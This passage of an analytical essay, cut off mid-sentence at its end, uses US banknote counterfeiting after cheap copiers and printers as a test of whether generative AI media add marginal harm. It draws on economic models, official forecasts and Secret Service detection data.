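# Do cheaper tools make old harms worse? Banknote counterfeiting after colour copiers as a test for generative media

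## The claim that cheaper tools add little harm, and why banknotes can test it

For most of its history, banknote counterfeiting required a printing press, engraved plates and trade skills. In the 1980s, colour copiers good enough to reproduce a note became available in ordinary offices, and scanners, home computers and inkjet printers later made this possible at home. Police forces and central banks counted fakes throughout, so there is a long record of what happened to an old crime when its tools became cheap.

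Generative media (images, audio, video and text that AI models produce) have raised the same question since about 2022. Forged photographs, impersonated voices and invented documents existed before, but the models made them quick and nearly free to produce. Some researchers conclude that the added harm is small, because anyone who badly wanted a fake could already get one. Others expect cheap tools to bring in people who would never otherwise have made a fake.

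### The argument that the harm was already possible

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made the best-known case that generative AI would do little to worsen misinformation. They considered the fears that AI would make it more plentiful, more convincing and more personalised. On quantity, they reasoned that extra supply spreads further only if existing supply is short or people want more misinformation than they can find, and they saw evidence for neither. False stories were already free and plentiful, but the average internet user consumed very little of them, and a small, very active group sought most of them out. On quality, they pointed out that forgers had been able to make plausible pictures with Photoshop for decades. Reliable news also outweighs misleading content so heavily that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than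 that of reliable news to reverse this. On personalisation, they argued that the main obstacle was the cost of reaching people, which generative models do not lower.

The general argument is that determined offenders could already do the harm before the tool existed, and that factors other than a lack of tools limited it, such as the cost of distribution, the limited attention of an audience or the caution of the intended victims. A cheaper tool would therefore hardly change the amount of harm. This argument does not depend on the tools being poor. A perfect forgery that nobody sees does as little damage as a clumsy one, so better models do not refute the argument by themselves.

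In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) restated this claim after the elections of 2023 and 2024. They wrote that AI-made falsehoods matter only if the models add more misinformation than reliable information, and the misinformation then reaches people and persuades them. They saw reaching people as the main bottleneck, since time and attention are limited. They were hardly more worried about persuasion, and cited an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on votes in American general elections. They also noted that anyone could already mislead voters by slowing down a video or taking a photograph out of context.

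The most recent version of the claim also considers the offender's costs and returns. In *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, Chauchard and Garimella (2026) studied WhatsApp images donated by users in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. AI had made only about one in ninety of the images, and most of those were harmless. The paper attributes the low figure partly to the difficulty of using the tools, to audiences' distrust of glossy synthetic pictures, and to "cheapfakes", crude manipulations made without AI, which were cheaper and more persuasive. Better tools than those of 2024 may remove the difficulty and the gloss, but a real photograph with a false caption will stay cheap.

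Denyse O'Leary, a journalist, had already compared deepfakes with counterfeit money in 2024, in Mind Matters' *If Information Is Wealth, Are Deepfakes a Form of Counterfeiting?* O'Leary argued that counterfeiters have always existed but never overwhelmed real currency or stopped its spread. That is a very weak test of harm, because a currency can survive while shopkeepers lose far more than they used to. O'Leary also notes that issuers kept adding features that made their money harder to fake, and those features cost money.

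Simon, Altay and Mercier make a much narrower claim than the general claim that cheaper fakery of any kind adds little harm. They drew their evidence mostly from rich democracies, and they named non-consensual pornography, identity theft and scams as other problems, which excessive worry about misinformation might overshadow. The general claim extends theirs into areas where they did not defend it, and banknotes can test that extension.

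### The opposing claim: more offenders, more often

The opposing view is that a fall in cost changes who offends and how often. The National Research Council, an advisory body of the US national academies, applied this view to banknotes in a 2006 report to the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints US notes. It found that from the mid-1980s, advanced copiers and scanner-computer-printer systems had created a new class of "casual counterfeiters", who worked alone with few or no traditional skills. The report sorted counterfeiters into five groups: primitive counterfeiters, who alter notes by hand; hobbyists, who occasionally use ordinary desktop equipment; petty criminals, who invest in specialised equipment; professional groups; and states, which may own the same machinery as the government they are imitating. The Council expected cheaper equipment to draw in more hobbyists, let petty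 criminals expand, and perhaps make the trade more lucrative for professionals. It was less sure why people choose to counterfeit, which it said was harder to understand than the equipment.

Total harm can be written as the number of offenders, times the attempts each makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the loss from each success. Those who see little danger tend to look at determined offenders, whose uplift is small. Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's ability to do harm, compared with what that person could do without it. But the number of offenders and the attempts each makes can grow even if determined offenders gain nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 skilled printers each put 10,000 false notes into circulation in a year. A colour copier gives them no uplift, because their presses do better work. If copiers also lead 10,000 office workers to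 circulate 50 notes each, the number of false notes put into circulation that year rises from 1,000,000 to 1,500,000.

That case is one of addition, because fakes made with the new tool come on top of the old ones. If the 100 printers had instead sold their presses and bought copiers, that would have been substitution. Every fake would then have been a digital counterfeit, made with a copier or with a scanner, computer and printer, but the total would not have changed.

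Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, make a similar case about AI models whose parameters anyone can download. One professional team can strip the safeguards from such a model and republish it, and ordinary users then need only download the result. They concede that the largest models still take so much computing power and expertise to run and adapt that the added danger lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

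### Marginal risk as a method

Marginal risk is the harm a new tool adds beyond what existing tools and defences already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step procedure for assessing it, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The procedure was written for general-purpose models with downloadable parameters, and one of the paper's two worked examples concerns sexual images altered without the subject's consent.

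1. The analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is individuals or online groups who alter pictures of people they know and of public figures.
2. The analyst describes the risk that exists without the new models. Photoshop had long served this purpose, and users of a Telegram bot that ran on older techniques had generated over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.
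3. Existing defences come next. Social media platforms can curb the spread of such images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates takedowns across them.
4. The analyst then looks for evidence of harm beyond that starting point. Users can adapt open models to produce images of one particular person, and once somebody shares the adapted model, people without expertise find it much easier to use than Photoshop. Several real incidents had already done clear harm.
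5. Next comes the question of how easily defenders could respond. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so keeping them out of circulation is generally not feasible. Action against models tailored for this abuse is feasible, as is action against the images.
6. Finally the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Offenders will go on misusing models already released, whatever safeguards later ones carry, and they may move to anonymous or encrypted platforms.

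Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal, or additional, risk in this case considerable. They then applied the same six steps to the automated search for software vulnerabilities and judged the marginal risk low, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. The method can therefore yield a high estimate as readily as a low one. They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the steps and found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it is insufficient to demonstrate an added risk. The study of disinformation had a gap that Simon and Altay would recognise, because the author estimated the cost of making content but not the cost of distributing it, which is probably higher.

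The method has limits, some of which its authors state. It offers no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of a release, and it misses dangers that nobody has thought of. Its results also depend on the choice of baseline. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases across successive releases can compound into a large one even when each looks acceptable alone, and they report that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. For banknotes, this would mean that each year's copier adds little harm compared with the previous year's, but twenty years of copiers may have added a great deal compared with a world that had only printing presses.

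*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who co-wrote the framework, argues that the speed of human and organisational change limits how fast AI transforms society more than progress in capabilities does. It calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. The paper treats a bottleneck as the start of an analysis, so it gives less support than it may seem to the argument that the limit lies elsewhere. Slow clinical trials, for example, are a real reason to doubt that AI will soon cure most diseases, but the next question, they write, is whether testing could become faster. The same reasoning applies to harms as well as benefits. If shopkeepers' caution limits counterfeiting, the next questions are what keeps shopkeepers cautious, what that costs, and whether their caution would hold against better fakes.

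### What a counterfeit note does, and what the police count

A counterfeit note harms whoever holds it last. A shop assistant who accepts a fake $20 note for $5 of goods hands over the goods and $15 in genuine change. If the shop unknowingly gives the note to another customer, the loss passes to that customer. A bank that recognises the fake keeps it and pays nothing, so the last holder loses the full face value. Counterfeiting also burdens people who never handle a fake, because issuers pay for new designs and shops pay for detectors and spend time on verification, meaning any check that a note is genuine.

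The National Research Council described counterfeiting as a flow from production through stockpiling to passing and circulation. Seized counterfeits are notes that police caught before they circulated, often in a stockpile. Passed counterfeits are notes that somebody accepted before anyone detected them. Passed notes are the better measure of harm because they have cost a victim money. Seizures depend heavily on police work and offenders' habits. A single raid on a print shop can inflate a year's total, while a casual counterfeiter who prints a few notes and spends them the next day leaves almost no stockpile to find.

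Neither count includes a fake that nobody noticed. If *C* counterfeits enter circulation in a year and people or machines detect a share *d* of them, the recorded number is *d* × *C*. Better sorting machines at banks raise *d*, as does a shift from good fakes to crude ones, so the recorded number can rise even when *C* does not. A shopkeeper who spots a false note and spends it elsewhere delays its recording. This problem is smaller for banknotes than for most objects of crime, because notes in everyday use keep returning to banks that check them. Excellent fakes, and fakes that circulate far from any bank, can still go unrecorded for a long time.

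### Why banknotes make a good test, and where the comparison is weak

People in disputes about misinformation rarely agree on what counts as a fake, but a banknote is counterfeit if it did not come from the issuer. In the United States, a single police agency, the Secret Service, has counted counterfeits for decades, both before and after cheap copying arrived. The usual measure, parts per million (ppm), is the number of counterfeits detected in a year per million genuine notes in circulation, so it allows for growth in the money supply. The loss from each passed counterfeit is also known, because it is the note's face value.

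The comparison with banknotes has serious weaknesses. Nobody can redesign a face or a voice the way a central bank can redesign a banknote. An offender must hand each note to someone who can inspect it and may remember who passed it, whereas a digital file can reach thousands of people at almost no cost. No institution checks photographs as banks check money. Checking would not remove the harm of fake sexual images anyway, because the person shown suffers even when every viewer knows the image is fake.

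Most of these differences make counterfeiting the easier case for the argument. Counterfeiters face tight bottlenecks and well-organised defenders, so if cheap tools still raised counterfeiting, the claim is doubtful for fakes that spread freely. If counterfeiting stayed low, the result applies only to fields with comparable bottlenecks and defences. Political deception may be an exception, because a false photograph of a candidate has to compete for attention with everything else online, while a false banknote can be used in any shop.

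### Findings that would support the argument or count against it

If the argument is right, digital counterfeits should replace press-printed ones while passed notes per million stay roughly level, even in countries and years with weak defences. Most people arrested would be offenders who already had the skills or connections. Controls inside copiers and printers would make little difference to the total, because the difficulty of production never limited it.

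If cheap equipment added to counterfeiting, the number of fake notes passed would rise after it arrived, while press-printed fakes continued. Many offenders would have no printing skill and would make a few notes each. Notes that are easy to copy would be counterfeited most, and losses would fall after an issuer introduced features that a scanner cannot capture. Any of these findings would count against the claim that cheaper tools add little harm, and several together would be hard to reconcile with it.

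A low and steady total is the hardest result to interpret. The National Research Council put the American rate at about five counterfeits per million notes in 2002, some fifteen years after colour copiers arrived. But by then the Bureau of Engraving and Printing had added new features to its notes to stay ahead of those copiers. The rate may have been low because the defences worked or because the threat was never large, and we can't tell which from one country's total. We can tell by comparing two places or periods in which the same printers were on sale but the notes had different protection. Even then, a level total leaves out the cost of keeping it level, which should be counted as part of what the tools added. A growing digital share is also ambiguous without the total, because digital counterfeits could be replacing other counterfeits or adding to them.

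## What economic theory and early forecasts predicted

Economists usually assume that people take up counterfeiting when it is profitable. In the 1980s the Bureau of Engraving and Printing and the Federal Reserve Board, which governs the US central bank, began commissioning forecasts of how colour copiers would affect counterfeiting. The forecasters concentrated on who would have access to the copiers, while the economists' predictions also depend heavily on how central banks and shopkeepers react.

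### Four factors, and which of them a cheaper tool changes

Written as a formula, the four factors that make up a year's harm are:

*harm = offenders × fakes per offender × share that succeed × loss per success*

A cheaper tool most directly increases the number of offenders, since price and skill had kept most people out. It can also raise the number of fakes each offender makes, but those fakes still have to be passed. Judson (2025), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, explains that large runs are hard to turn into money because a trader who has lost money on one batch becomes wary of whoever brought it. A gang therefore has to spread its notes ever more widely, and its costs rise as victims and local police learn what to look for. Cheaper printing does little for a gang whose main difficulty is distribution, much as Simon and Altay would expect.

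Defenders have most of the influence over the share of fakes that succeed, which depends on how hard the note is to imitate, how closely people look at it, and how often police find fakes before anyone spends them. A better printer also raises that share by making fakes harder to spot. The issuer limits the loss from each successful fake by choosing which denominations to issue, though an offender who is confident in a fake may switch from $20 to $100 notes.

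Losses equal the number of fakes times their average value times the share that people accept, so defenders can offset a rise in the number only by cutting the accepted share in proportion. If cheap equipment leads to ten times as many fakes of the same value, losses stay level only if the accepted share falls to a tenth of what it was, for instance from 50 per cent to 5 per cent.

### How many notes pay for the machine

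In 1985 only two companies sold colour copiers, and the machines cost more than $40,000, according to the National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993). The Council's committee forecast that in 1995 inkjet printers would cost $1,000 or less, and a complete home system with computer, scanner and printer would cost about $2,500.

Suppose an offender prints only $20 notes and spends half of them. Each printed note then brings in $10 on average, so a $40,000 copier pays for itself after 4,000 notes and a $1,000 printer after 100. Both pass rates in the table are illustrative assumptions.

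| Equipment | Price | Break-even if 50% pass | Break-even if 5% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour copier, 1985 | $40,000 | 4,000 notes | 40,000 notes |
| Complete home system, forecast for 1995 | $2,500 | 250 notes | 2,500 notes |
| Inkjet printer alone, forecast for 1995 | $1,000 | 100 notes | 1,000 notes |
| Printer the offender already owns | Paper and ink only | Almost none | Very few |

Spending 2,000 of the 4,000 notes one at a time would take a group months, whereas one person could spend 50 in a few weekends. The bottom row matters most because people buy printers for letters and photographs, so a counterfeiter among them pays only for paper and ink. An office worker who stayed late to use an employer's copier was already in that position in 1985. Falling prices extended this opportunity from a small number of offices to millions of homes.

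Better checking raises the break-even point for anyone who buys a printer in order to counterfeit. It hardly changes the financial calculation for someone who already owns one, since a fake that costs a few cents is worth printing even if only one in twenty passes. Checking deters that person by raising the risk of arrest. An offender meets an average of one refusal per success at a pass rate of 50 per cent, and nineteen at a pass rate of 5 per cent. If each refusal carried a 2 per cent chance of arrest (another assumption), the risk of arrest for each $20 gained would rise from about 2 per cent to about 32 per cent.

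*The Social Costs of Currency Counterfeiting* (2015), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, sets out the same decision in general form, drawing on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment. On average an offender gains if

*(1 − π) × V > π × F + K*

where *π* is the chance of detection, *V* the face value of the fakes, *F* the punishment expressed in money and *K* the cost of production. A cheaper tool lowers *K* and leaves the rest alone. Detection counts twice, because it reduces the expected takings and raises the expected punishment. Once *K* is close to zero, detection and punishment have to do all the deterring. Someone who prints $200 and would regard a conviction as a $10,000 loss gains only if the chance of detection is below about 2 per cent. Small-scale counterfeiting therefore appeals to people who feel almost certain of getting away with it, or who do not think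 about the risk at all.

### How the issuer responds

A central bank can change its notes when copying becomes easier. Lengwiler (1997), in *A model of money counterfeits*, analysed this as a game between a central bank and a counterfeiter. The bank chooses the design that minimises the cost of producing notes plus the expected losses of honest people whose fake notes are confiscated. The counterfeiter chooses whatever brings the highest expected return. The game typically has a single equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change. That equilibrium has either no counterfeiting or a great deal of it, depending mainly on the note's face value.

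A simplified case shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose the counterfeiter prints nothing if a note's design makes every fake unprofitable, and as many fakes as possible otherwise. A half-secure note then wastes money, because the bank pays for extra features without stopping the counterfeiter. The bank does best either by buying enough security to stop counterfeiting or by issuing a cheap note and accepting the losses. According to Judson, the bank is more likely to pay for security when the note has a high value and is expensive to copy.

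Adding a security device to banknotes can cost nearly as much as tolerating counterfeits. Chant (2004), in *Counterfeiting*, a Bank of Canada working paper, put the Canadian public's losses from fake notes at $6 million in 2001. Chant also estimated that a device costing two cents a note would eventually add $6 million a year to the cost of replacing worn notes. A central bank that compared only these two sums would have had no clear reason to prefer either option, and a small rise in counterfeiting would have favoured the device. Chant also counts other costs of counterfeiting, including detectors, staff training and shops' refusal of certain notes, which strengthen the case for the device.

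On this account, a steady fall in copier prices need not produce a steady rise in fakes. Counterfeiting could stay near zero for years and then jump. Alternatively, the bank could adopt a more secure design, in which case the tool's marginal risk would appear as higher printing costs for the bank, with no rise in the fakes police record. Lengwiler's prediction that counterfeiting is either zero or high does not describe real currencies well, since the American rate of about five per million in 2002 was neither. The model also has only one counterfeiter, whereas real offenders vary, and a design that makes counterfeiting unprofitable for one may leave it worthwhile for another.

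Nosal and Wallace reached a more extreme result in *A Model of (the Threat of) Counterfeiting*. In their model, the currency cannot circulate if fakes are cheap enough to make; otherwise it circulates and nobody counterfeits it. *The Social Costs of Currency Counterfeiting* also covers later work by Li and Rocheteau, who found that the threat of counterfeiting can affect the value of money and economic output even when no fakes are in circulation. These models contain only genuine notes and counterfeits, so nobody can switch to a bank card, and in Nosal and Wallace's model the chance of spotting a fake does not depend on how hard people look.

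### How the public responds

Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, made that care a choice. In their model, honest people exchange notes with strangers and with banks. Before accepting a note, each person decides how much effort to put into checking it. Effort raises the chance of catching a fake, and a better fake lowers it. Banks catch fakes at a fixed rate. Anyone may become a counterfeiter and may choose how good a fake to make, though better ones cost more. Every counterfeiter expects to produce the same number of notes and to pay the same legal penalty in the end. New counterfeiters keep entering until the trade no longer makes a profit, which happens when

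*share passed × notes made × face value = production cost + legal penalty*

The part of the model that deals with honest people resembles the game of hot potato. A person loses money only by accepting a fake without noticing and then offering it to someone who does notice. People therefore check more carefully when fakes are more common, and also when others check carefully, because a fake is then harder to pass on.

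If production becomes cheaper, counterfeiting becomes profitable and more people take it up, until the public checks notes carefully enough to remove the profit. But people make that extra effort only if they are more likely to be holding a fake, so their vigilance cannot bring the number of fakes back down to its old level. Quercioli and Smith prove that when production costs fall, checking effort, the quality of fakes and the share of notes that are counterfeit all rise. This result counts against the claim that cheaper tools add little harm.

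Heavier penalties and notes that are easier to check both lower the counterfeiting rate. Easier checking lets people catch a larger share of fakes with less effort. Canada introduced multicoloured notes between 1970 and 1976, when few people could print in colour, and the rate of passed counterfeits fell by 93 to 99 per cent, depending on the note. Quercioli and Smith describe the effect as temporary.

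The model also predicts that people examine valuable notes more closely and that counterfeiters respond by making better copies of them. American data fit this. Quercioli and Smith's figures for 1995 to 2008 imply that about 67 per cent of recorded fake $5 notes had been passed rather than seized, compared with 47 per cent of $20 notes and 36 per cent of $100 notes. The $20 figure is close to the 50 per cent in the break-even example, but it does not measure how often shop assistants accept a fake, because it leaves out notes they refuse and hand back.

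Quercioli and Smith report that until the mid-1980s roughly 10 per cent of American counterfeit money got into circulation before anyone detected it, and that by the 2000s roughly 80 per cent did. They attribute the change mainly to scanners and colour printers, which spread among counterfeiters between 1994 and 1998. Digitally printed notes rose from 14 per cent of the counterfeit $20 notes passed in 1995 to 88 per cent in 1998. Among passed counterfeit $100 notes the share reached only 53 per cent, as one would expect if a fake has to be better to pass as a higher-value note.

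Their theorem supports this explanation less firmly than they suggest. In the model, a larger proportion of fakes gets into circulation only if checks catch a smaller share of them, but the proof guarantees a rise in the number of passed notes only if checks do not catch a smaller share. The proportion and the number can both rise if the number of fakes grows faster than detection weakens, but the model does not guarantee this.

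The model's assumptions also fit casual counterfeiters badly. It gives every counterfeiter the same output, but someone who prints five notes makes far fewer than a professional. A fixed penalty is large relative to the gain from five notes, so it should discourage such small runs. But the model also assumes that every counterfeiter is eventually caught, and someone who makes five notes and stops may never be.

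### From the printer to the till

Quercioli and Smith combine the work of police and shopkeepers in one number, the share of fakes that pass. The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) matches the defences to the four stages of a fake's route.

1. At the production stage, the issuer makes notes hard to imitate, and manufacturers build printers and software that refuse to copy them.
2. Police can seize the stockpile, which may be a warehouse or just the offender's pocket.
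3. Training for cash handlers and machines that test notes both make passing harder.
4. In circulation, a holder may recognise a fake and hand it in, or a bank's machines may remove it.

The committee found the last stage poorly defended. A person who hands in a fake receives nothing for it and may have to answer questions from the police. The committee's own members agreed they would rather destroy a counterfeit or keep it as a souvenir than contact the authorities. Machines in shops are also of limited help because they usually return a rejected note to the person who offered it.

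Cheap equipment changes how fakes move through these stages. Chant explains that counterfeiters who used offset presses were vulnerable to police raids because the presses were bulky and hard to hide, and because they printed long runs and stored them. Casual counterfeiters keep almost no stockpile, so police lose the stage at which they had been most effective. Cheap equipment therefore lets in more offenders and also raises the share of their fakes that reach a shop, which means defenders do not fully control the success rate.

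A later committee expressed the stages as equations in the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007). If printing, seizures and spending habits stay constant, the value of counterfeits in circulation settles at

*y = s(ρ − c) / ((1 − s)θ + β)*

Here *ρ* is the value of fakes that counterfeiters print in a year, *c* is the value that police confiscate from stockpiles, and *s* is the share of attempts to pass a fake that succeed. A holder tries to spend a note *θ* times a year, and banks remove fakes at a yearly rate *β*. Cheaper tools raise *ρ* and, by emptying stockpiles, lower *c*. A better-looking fake raises *s*.

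A National Research Council committee compared two hypothetical security features. The first was easy to imitate but easy to check, so it stopped 10 per cent of production and 90 per cent of attempts to spend the fakes. The second was hard to imitate but hard to check, so it stopped 90 per cent of production and 10 per cent of attempts to spend them. Assuming notes changed hands about once a week, the committee found that the first feature left about a third as much counterfeit money in circulation as the second, because fakes that people rarely notice keep being spent.

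That ranking depends on counting the money in circulation at any one time. Each fake that enters circulation costs one holder its face value, however many hands it passes through first, so the yearly loss is *s*(*ρ* − *c*). Measured by yearly loss, the two features do equally well, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. The committee did not offer the model as a basis for policy. The model assumed that a fake is as likely to succeed on its first use as on later ones, and the committee had no field data from which to estimate the parameters.

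### What officials forecast between 1983 and 1993

The official forecasts came before most of this theory. From 1983, the Bureau of Engraving and Printing and the Federal Reserve Board sponsored studies by groups including the Battelle laboratories, the accountants Price Waterhouse, the consultants Arthur D. Little and the National Research Council. All the studies concluded that better and cheaper colour copiers and printers posed a very serious threat to American currency, and that the notes would soon need stronger protection. In 1985 a Council committee concluded that some people who were not habitual criminals would counterfeit if they had the means, thought the risk small, needed money badly and regarded the crime as harmless.

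The National Research Council's 1993 committee updated these studies with market data. It expected American sales of new kinds of colour printer, including inkjets, to grow from 121,000 in 1991 to nearly 2.5 million in 1995. It estimated that about 4.9 million colour printers would be attached to personal computers in the United States by then. Like the earlier committees, it considered printers a greater danger than copiers because printers cost less and worked with computers that people already had.

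The committee divided counterfeiters into three classes, and the Council's 2006 report later used five. Class I were opportunists who were not ordinarily criminals. The committee's example was an office worker short of a few hundred dollars who tries the copier at the end of the day or experiments at home with a scanner and printer. Class II were petty criminals, and Class III were professionals, including any supported by a government.

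The committee judged Class I, the casual counterfeiters, to be the greatest threat to the currency. Professionals made better fakes, but they printed in large volumes, bought special supplies and involved many people, so the Secret Service could normally find enough leads to track them down. Casual counterfeiters would be numerous, scattered and irregular, and would leave no pattern to follow. The public and small shopkeepers usually took notes without inspecting them carefully, and at times accepted even very poor copies. The committee therefore wanted the redesign to aim first at making casual copies look obviously wrong, through features in the notes or controls in the machines.

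The committee's evidence showed that copier counterfeiting was growing fast but was still small. According to the Secret Service, copiers produced $1 million in counterfeits in 1990 and $2 million in 1991, and the figure for 1992 was $6–8 million. The committee described this as doubling every year since 1989, although the last increase was at least a tripling. Presses still made 90 per cent of counterfeits. In 1991 Americans accepted $17.1 million in fakes, and the Secret Service seized another $87 million before it entered circulation.

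Inkjet fakes were newer still. The Secret Service had seen only a few before October 1992. In the next nine months it recorded 205 apparently unrelated cases, involving 2,283 notes with a face value of just over $66,000. That was a tiny fraction of the $20 million in counterfeits passed in the whole fiscal year, but the small size of the cases supports the committee's view of who was responsible. The average case involved about 11 notes with a face value of about $320. That would not have covered the price of a printer, even at the $1,000 forecast for 1995. Of the 115 cases involving $20 notes, 41 consisted of one or two notes. Some notes must have escaped detection, so the true takings were higher, but most of these counterfeiters had probably obtained their printers for some other purpose.

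The evidence on motive was weaker. The committee relied partly on a survey by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in which 40 per cent of Americans over the age of ten had taped music in the previous year. It inferred that many people will break the law when it is easy and the risk of being caught is small, but admitted that the analogy was far from perfect. Someone who tapes an album for personal use does not have to get a stranger to accept the copy as genuine.

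The committee's threat assessment gave figures for printer prices and sales but not for the counterfeits that would follow. Its clearest testable prediction was that casual users of office and home equipment would become the main problem. The United States issued its first redesigned note, a $100 bill, in 1996, so detection records from the following years reflect the response to the forecast as well as its accuracy.

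## What United States detection records show, 1991 to 2023

Anyone in the United States who finds a counterfeit note must hand it to the Secret Service, which records the denomination, the place and the method of production. According to the U.S. Treasury's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (2006), the Federal Reserve Banks found about 20 per cent of passed counterfeits while checking deposits from commercial banks. Shops, commercial banks and police sent in the rest. The records cover the whole period when copiers, scanners and inkjet printers became common.

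### The total, and what to divide it by

The Secret Service recorded $17.1 million in counterfeits passed in the United States in 1991 and $20 million in fiscal 1993 (US fiscal years end in September). The total reached $39.2 million in 1999, $56.2 million in 2005 and $102.0 million in 2023. The table converts these sums into 2023 prices with the consumer price index, then divides them by population and by the value of all US notes in circulation, at home and abroad. The circulation values for 1991 and 1993 are interpolated between the Treasury's figures for 1990 and 1995.

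| Year | Passed in the US | In 2023 prices | Per resident, in 2023 prices | Per $1 million of currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | $17.1 million | $38 million | 15 cents | $58 |
| 1993 | $20 million | $42 million | 16 cents | $59 |
| 1999 | $39.2 million | $72 million | 26 cents | $65 |
| 2005 | $56.2 million | $88 million | 30 cents | $74 |
| 2023 | $102.0 million | $102 million | 30 cents | $44 |

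The loss grew sixfold in cash terms and a little under threefold after inflation. The real loss per resident doubled between 1991 and 2005, then stayed level. As a share of currency, passed fakes rose by more than a quarter up to 2005, then fell by 40 per cent, ending below their 1991 level. Depending on the measure, the same records can therefore support a claim that counterfeiting soared, levelled off or declined.

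Judson emphasises the decline in passed fakes relative to the stock of notes. The stock grew more than fourfold, from roughly $540 billion in September 2001 to $2.3 trillion in 2023, while the value of passed fakes rose about two and a half times. The $540 billion figure probably belongs to 2000, because the Treasury put the stock at $612 billion at the end of 2001. Measured from the end of 2001, the stock grew by a factor of 3.8 and the value of passed fakes by a factor of 2.1, so fakes still declined relative to the stock.

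The value of currency is a good denominator only if people spend the notes. Much of the growth came from $100 notes, whose total value rose fivefold between 2000 and 2023, and people in many countries keep those as savings. Saved notes add to the denominator but create no opportunities to pass fakes. Between 2005 and 2023, the value of fake $100s passed for every $1 million of genuine ones fell from about $74 to $41, or 45 per cent. For all smaller notes, which people mostly spend, the rate fell by only about a fifth. Payments also moved to cards in these years. Fakes per cash payment would be the fairest measure of a shopkeeper's exposure, but none of these series includes it.

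The National Research Council's 2006 committee described the passed total as approximately constant, at $40 million to $50 million a year. That is accurate to within a few million dollars for 1998 to 2004. But the total had been half as large in 1993, and the committee's own table lists $56.2 million for 2005. It then rose to $64.1 million in 2008 and $80.6 million in 2012. The stable period began just after inkjet counterfeiting had taken off, so anyone who relied on the committee's description would conclude that cheap printers had not changed the total.

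On any of these measures, counterfeiting is minor compared with other frauds. Judson and Porter's *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation Worldwide* compares the 2005 figure of $56.2 million with about $1 billion that commercial banks lost to cheque fraud. Judson puts credit card fraud at $12 billion in 2021. These comparisons help in judging how much counterfeiting matters to the economy, but not whether printers made it worse.

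### Why fake $100s almost disappeared from the Federal Reserve's count

The steepest fall is in the number of fake $100 notes that the Federal Reserve detects for every million it processes. Judson reports 56.7 per million in 1996, 41.3 in 2000, 21.1 in 2004, 12.3 in 2012 and 7.6 in 2023, an overall fall of 87 per cent.

Judson's selected years omit 2005, when the rate jumped to 44.1 per million after deposits from Peru brought in a large batch of "supernotes". These are very good fakes printed by intaglio, the engraved-plate process that the US government uses, and the Secret Service attributes them to North Korea. At the Federal Reserve offices that handle little foreign cash, the 2005 rate was 27.6 per million. The episode does not alter the long decline, but it shows how much one source of fakes can change the overall rate.

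A more serious difficulty is that the Federal Reserve sees only fakes that have got past shops and commercial banks. In 2006 the U.S. Treasury estimated that the Secret Service received five times as many passed counterfeits as the Federal Reserve found. By 2023, according to Judson, the Secret Service received about thirty times as many. If commercial banks improve their checks, or if fakes become cruder, fewer reach the Federal Reserve and its rate falls, even when as many people have lost money.

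The National Research Council used a figure of about five counterfeits per million notes for 2002, which matches the Federal Reserve's detection rate for all denominations that year. The figure therefore also leaves out most of the fakes that the public accepted, and about a third of the notes in its denominator were $1 bills, which hardly anyone counterfeits.

Estimates of the share of notes in circulation that are fake have fallen even faster, partly because the method changed. In 2006 the Treasury estimated fewer than one in 10,000 notes, and Judson's best estimate for 2023 is about one in 80,000. The Treasury's figure covered the whole world, while Judson's covers the United States and assumes that a typical fake lasts about a month before detection. If fakes last one month in both years and, as Judson assumes, half of all currency is abroad, the passed totals give about one in 81,000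 for 2005 and one in 135,000 for 2023. That is a fall of 40 per cent, the same as the fall in passed fakes relative to currency. A shorter life for each fake would also lower the number in circulation without reducing victims' losses.

### Did digital notes replace printed ones or add to them?

The Secret Service gave the 2006 committee a breakdown of fiscal 2005 counterfeits by production method. It is the best single test in the American record of whether newer methods replaced older ones or added to them.

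| Method | Passed in the US | Seized in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Inkjet printers | $29.2 million | $5.9 million |
| Copiers and laser printers | $2.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Offset presses in the United States | $2.3 million | $1.6 million |
| Offset presses abroad | $21.2 million | $1.3 million |
| Intaglio presses abroad | $1.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Total | $56.2 million | $14.7 million |

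Digital counterfeits made up $31.3 million of the $56.2 million passed, leaving $24.9 million in press-printed notes. The total for fiscal 1993 was $20 million, which included some copier and inkjet notes. Prices rose by about 35 per cent in between, so that total equalled about $27 million in 2005 money. Press-printed notes had therefore roughly held their value after inflation while digital notes grew from a few million dollars to more than half the total, which suggests that digital notes did not merely replace press-printed ones.

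The press work of 2005 was almost all foreign, however. Presses in the United States supplied only $2.3 million, which suggests that American counterfeiters had largely given them up. Data from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put an upper limit on the size of that switch. According to GAO's *Counterfeit U.S. Currency Abroad* (1996), foreign-made notes had exceeded American-made ones among those passed in the country every year since 1991, and their share reached about 66 per cent in fiscal 1994. American counterfeiters therefore supplied less than $10 million of the fiscal 1993 total, or $13.5 million in 2005 prices. In 2005 they supplied $33.6 million. Even if digital notes replaced all the domestic press work that had disappeared, they replaced no more than about $11 million of it, so at least $20 million in digital notes was additional.

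That estimate rests on two years twelve years apart, and it has weaknesses:

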